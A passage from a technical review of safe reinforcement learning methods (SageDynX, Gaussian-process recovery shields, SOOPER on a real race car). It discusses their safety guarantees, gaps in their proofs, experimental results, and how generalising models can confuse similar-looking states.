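ActSafe resets the agent at the start of each episode, which isn't possible for a drone in flight. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) introduces SageDynX for an agent that learns from a single continuous run. Every plan must keep the agent within its limits and end in a known safe set under all plausible models. The plan must also visit a state where the predictions are still uncertain under at least one of those models.

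If the agent follows the predicted path, it reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there. If it ends up elsewhere, the difference shows where the model was wrong. The agent doesn't have to return to the safe set after each measurement, as long as it always has a plan for getting back.

The proof limits how far the real path can stray from the predicted one. If each prediction is off by at most e and a difference between two states can grow by a factor of L per step, the two paths differ after h steps by at most

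e × (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

With L = 1.1, an error of 0.001 per step can grow to about 1.2 after 50 steps. A system that amplifies small differences therefore needs a very accurate model or short plans.

With high probability, the agent never breaks a limit and finds, in finite time, a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. Like ASE with its safe islands, it may miss a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe gap.

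In simulation, a drone had to follow a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances, and a car had to race around a track. In both tasks, the agent's total loss relative to a controller that knew the exact dynamics was about a tenth as large as for an agent that didn't learn or one that explored before pursuing the task. The program tested each plan on a finite sample of plausible models, so the experiments followed the theory only approximately. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per decision for the car.

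### A simple controller as a backup

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, check whether a simple controller could still return the agent to an invariant set after each action. An invariant set is a region that the system never leaves while the controller is running, and it is the continuous counterpart of a closed safe set. The designer supplies both the controller and the set.

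The Gaussian process predicts an ellipsoid for each of the next N steps, assuming the agent takes the proposed action once and the controller then takes over. The shield allows the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, the controller acts immediately.

As in *RECREG*, the risks permitted at each step add up. If each step has a risk of at most 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. Checking such a small risk by simulation with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 runs per decision, while a formula gives the ellipsoids directly.

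However, the paper sets the size of the ellipsoids with a formula for a single variable. In the 11 dimensions of Hopper, an ellipsoid of this size contains a normally distributed state only about 76% of the time, not 99.99%. The chance of crossing any one straight boundary is still at most 0.01%, which limits the effect of the error, but these chances add up over several boundaries, so the stated guarantee is too strong.

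At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any of the ten simulated tasks. It had some earlier, before the Gaussian process had enough data. The shield also reduced the agent's reward. When the agent had to move a balanced pole at a set speed, it earned 31, compared with 152 for a standard method that was safe 98% of the time.

In Hopper, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller alone kept the robot upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends heavily on the quality of this controller and the size of its invariant set. A large invariant set is hard to find for a hopping robot.

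### Tests on a real car

SOOPER, the algorithm of Wendl and colleagues, starts with a cautious policy learned from old data or in a simulator. This can be a neural network, so the designer doesn't need to work out an invariant set. The agent may take action a in state s at step t if

C + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d.

C is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and d is the budget. Q is a cautious estimate of the future cost if the backup policy takes over after this action. To calculate it, the agent adds a penalty to the cost of each simulated step where its model is uncertain. If the action fails the test, the backup policy acts instead.

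During training in the learned model, a simulated run ends whenever the backup policy would take over. The agent receives a low estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid triggering that policy when it can safely earn more. It also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it doesn't need a separate exploration phase like ActSafe's.

Wendl and colleagues state that, under regularity assumptions, this rule keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode. The running example suggests a gap in the argument. Suppose each fall costs 1, the budget is 0.05 and the model is exact. The shortcut and "back" each have an expected cost of at most 0.02 if the backup policy takes over afterwards, so the rule allows both. Because C stays at zero, the agent can keep looping between s1 and s2 until it lands in s3, as it could under a fixed risk limit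 per decision. There the backup policy goes left, and the episode ends in a fall 20% of the time and at the goal otherwise. The expected cost of this behaviour is therefore 0.2 without discounting, and still more than three times the budget with γ = 0.99.

The rule counts costs the agent has already incurred but not risks it has already taken. The theorem is about continuous systems with Gaussian noise, and nothing in the rule prevents the same build-up there. The problem doesn't arise in a deterministic system, because the cost after each action is exactly as predicted. The violation budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the problem by deducting each risk when the agent takes it.

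SOOPER stayed within its limits in all five simulated tasks where the backup policy came from a simulator with inaccurate dynamics. It also stayed within them when the backup policy came from recorded data, and in a task with camera images.

Wendl and colleagues also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and position measurements. Over five repetitions, it learned to earn about twice as much reward as the backup policy, while the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast physical system, but an average cost within the limit doesn't mean that every run avoided collisions.

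The experiments described above for dead-end avoidance, ActSafe, SageDynX and the three shields by Goodall and Belardinelli were all simulated. Related methods have been tested physically. As and colleagues mention earlier work on safety critics that included demonstrations on real hardware, as well as safe methods for tuning simple controllers with only a few parameters.

### When two situations look alike

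In a table, what is recorded about one state does not affect any other state. A model that generalises can confuse two states and wrongly apply what it learned about one to the other. Goodall and Belardinelli point out one cause in Atari games, where a single image can correspond to many game states.

Suppose the ledge in s4 is dry on 90% of visits and wet on the rest, but looks the same to the agent's camera either way. Jumping is always safe when the ledge is dry and fails half the time when it is wet. The agent's model therefore predicts a 5% risk on every visit. If the agent deletes the jump after its first fall, it can no longer jump even when the ledge is dry. If it instead uses a shield that blocks only actions with a predicted risk above 10%, it will also jump when the ledge is wet, with a 50% chance of falling.

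More data won't correct this, because it only makes the agent more certain of the 5% average. An ensemble won't reveal the problem either, since all its networks receive the same image and can agree on that average. The agent needs other information, such as a moisture reading or a memory of recent rain. World models that use earlier images can help if those images differ.

The same error can occur when the sensors distinguish the states but the model treats them as similar because they are close together. Many safe steps around a small wet patch can make the patch look safe, and one fall on it can make the dry ground nearby look dangerous. The regularity assumptions rule out patches where an action's effects change faster than the designer's limit, but the real ground may still have them.

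The violation counts in these experiments don't show how often this happens, because they also include every other kind of error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* provides some evidence of how many actions a critic can block unnecessarily. It added each critic to a finished policy and tested each combination for 500 episodes. In StaticEnv, neither combination had a violation, but Recovery RL replaced 41.7% of the actions and the newer method only 0.9%. Most of Recovery RL's replacements were therefore probably unnecessary. The paper attributes them mainly to the critic's assumption about the task policy, so they don't measure confusion between similar states.

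Critics also allow some unsafe actions. With the newer method, between 1.8% and 9.1% of test episodes still ended in a violation after training, depending on the task. Researchers could measure the critic's errors more directly with a simulator that can return to an earlier state. They could repeatedly try each blocked action from the exact state where the critic blocked it, and do the same for a sample of allowed actions.
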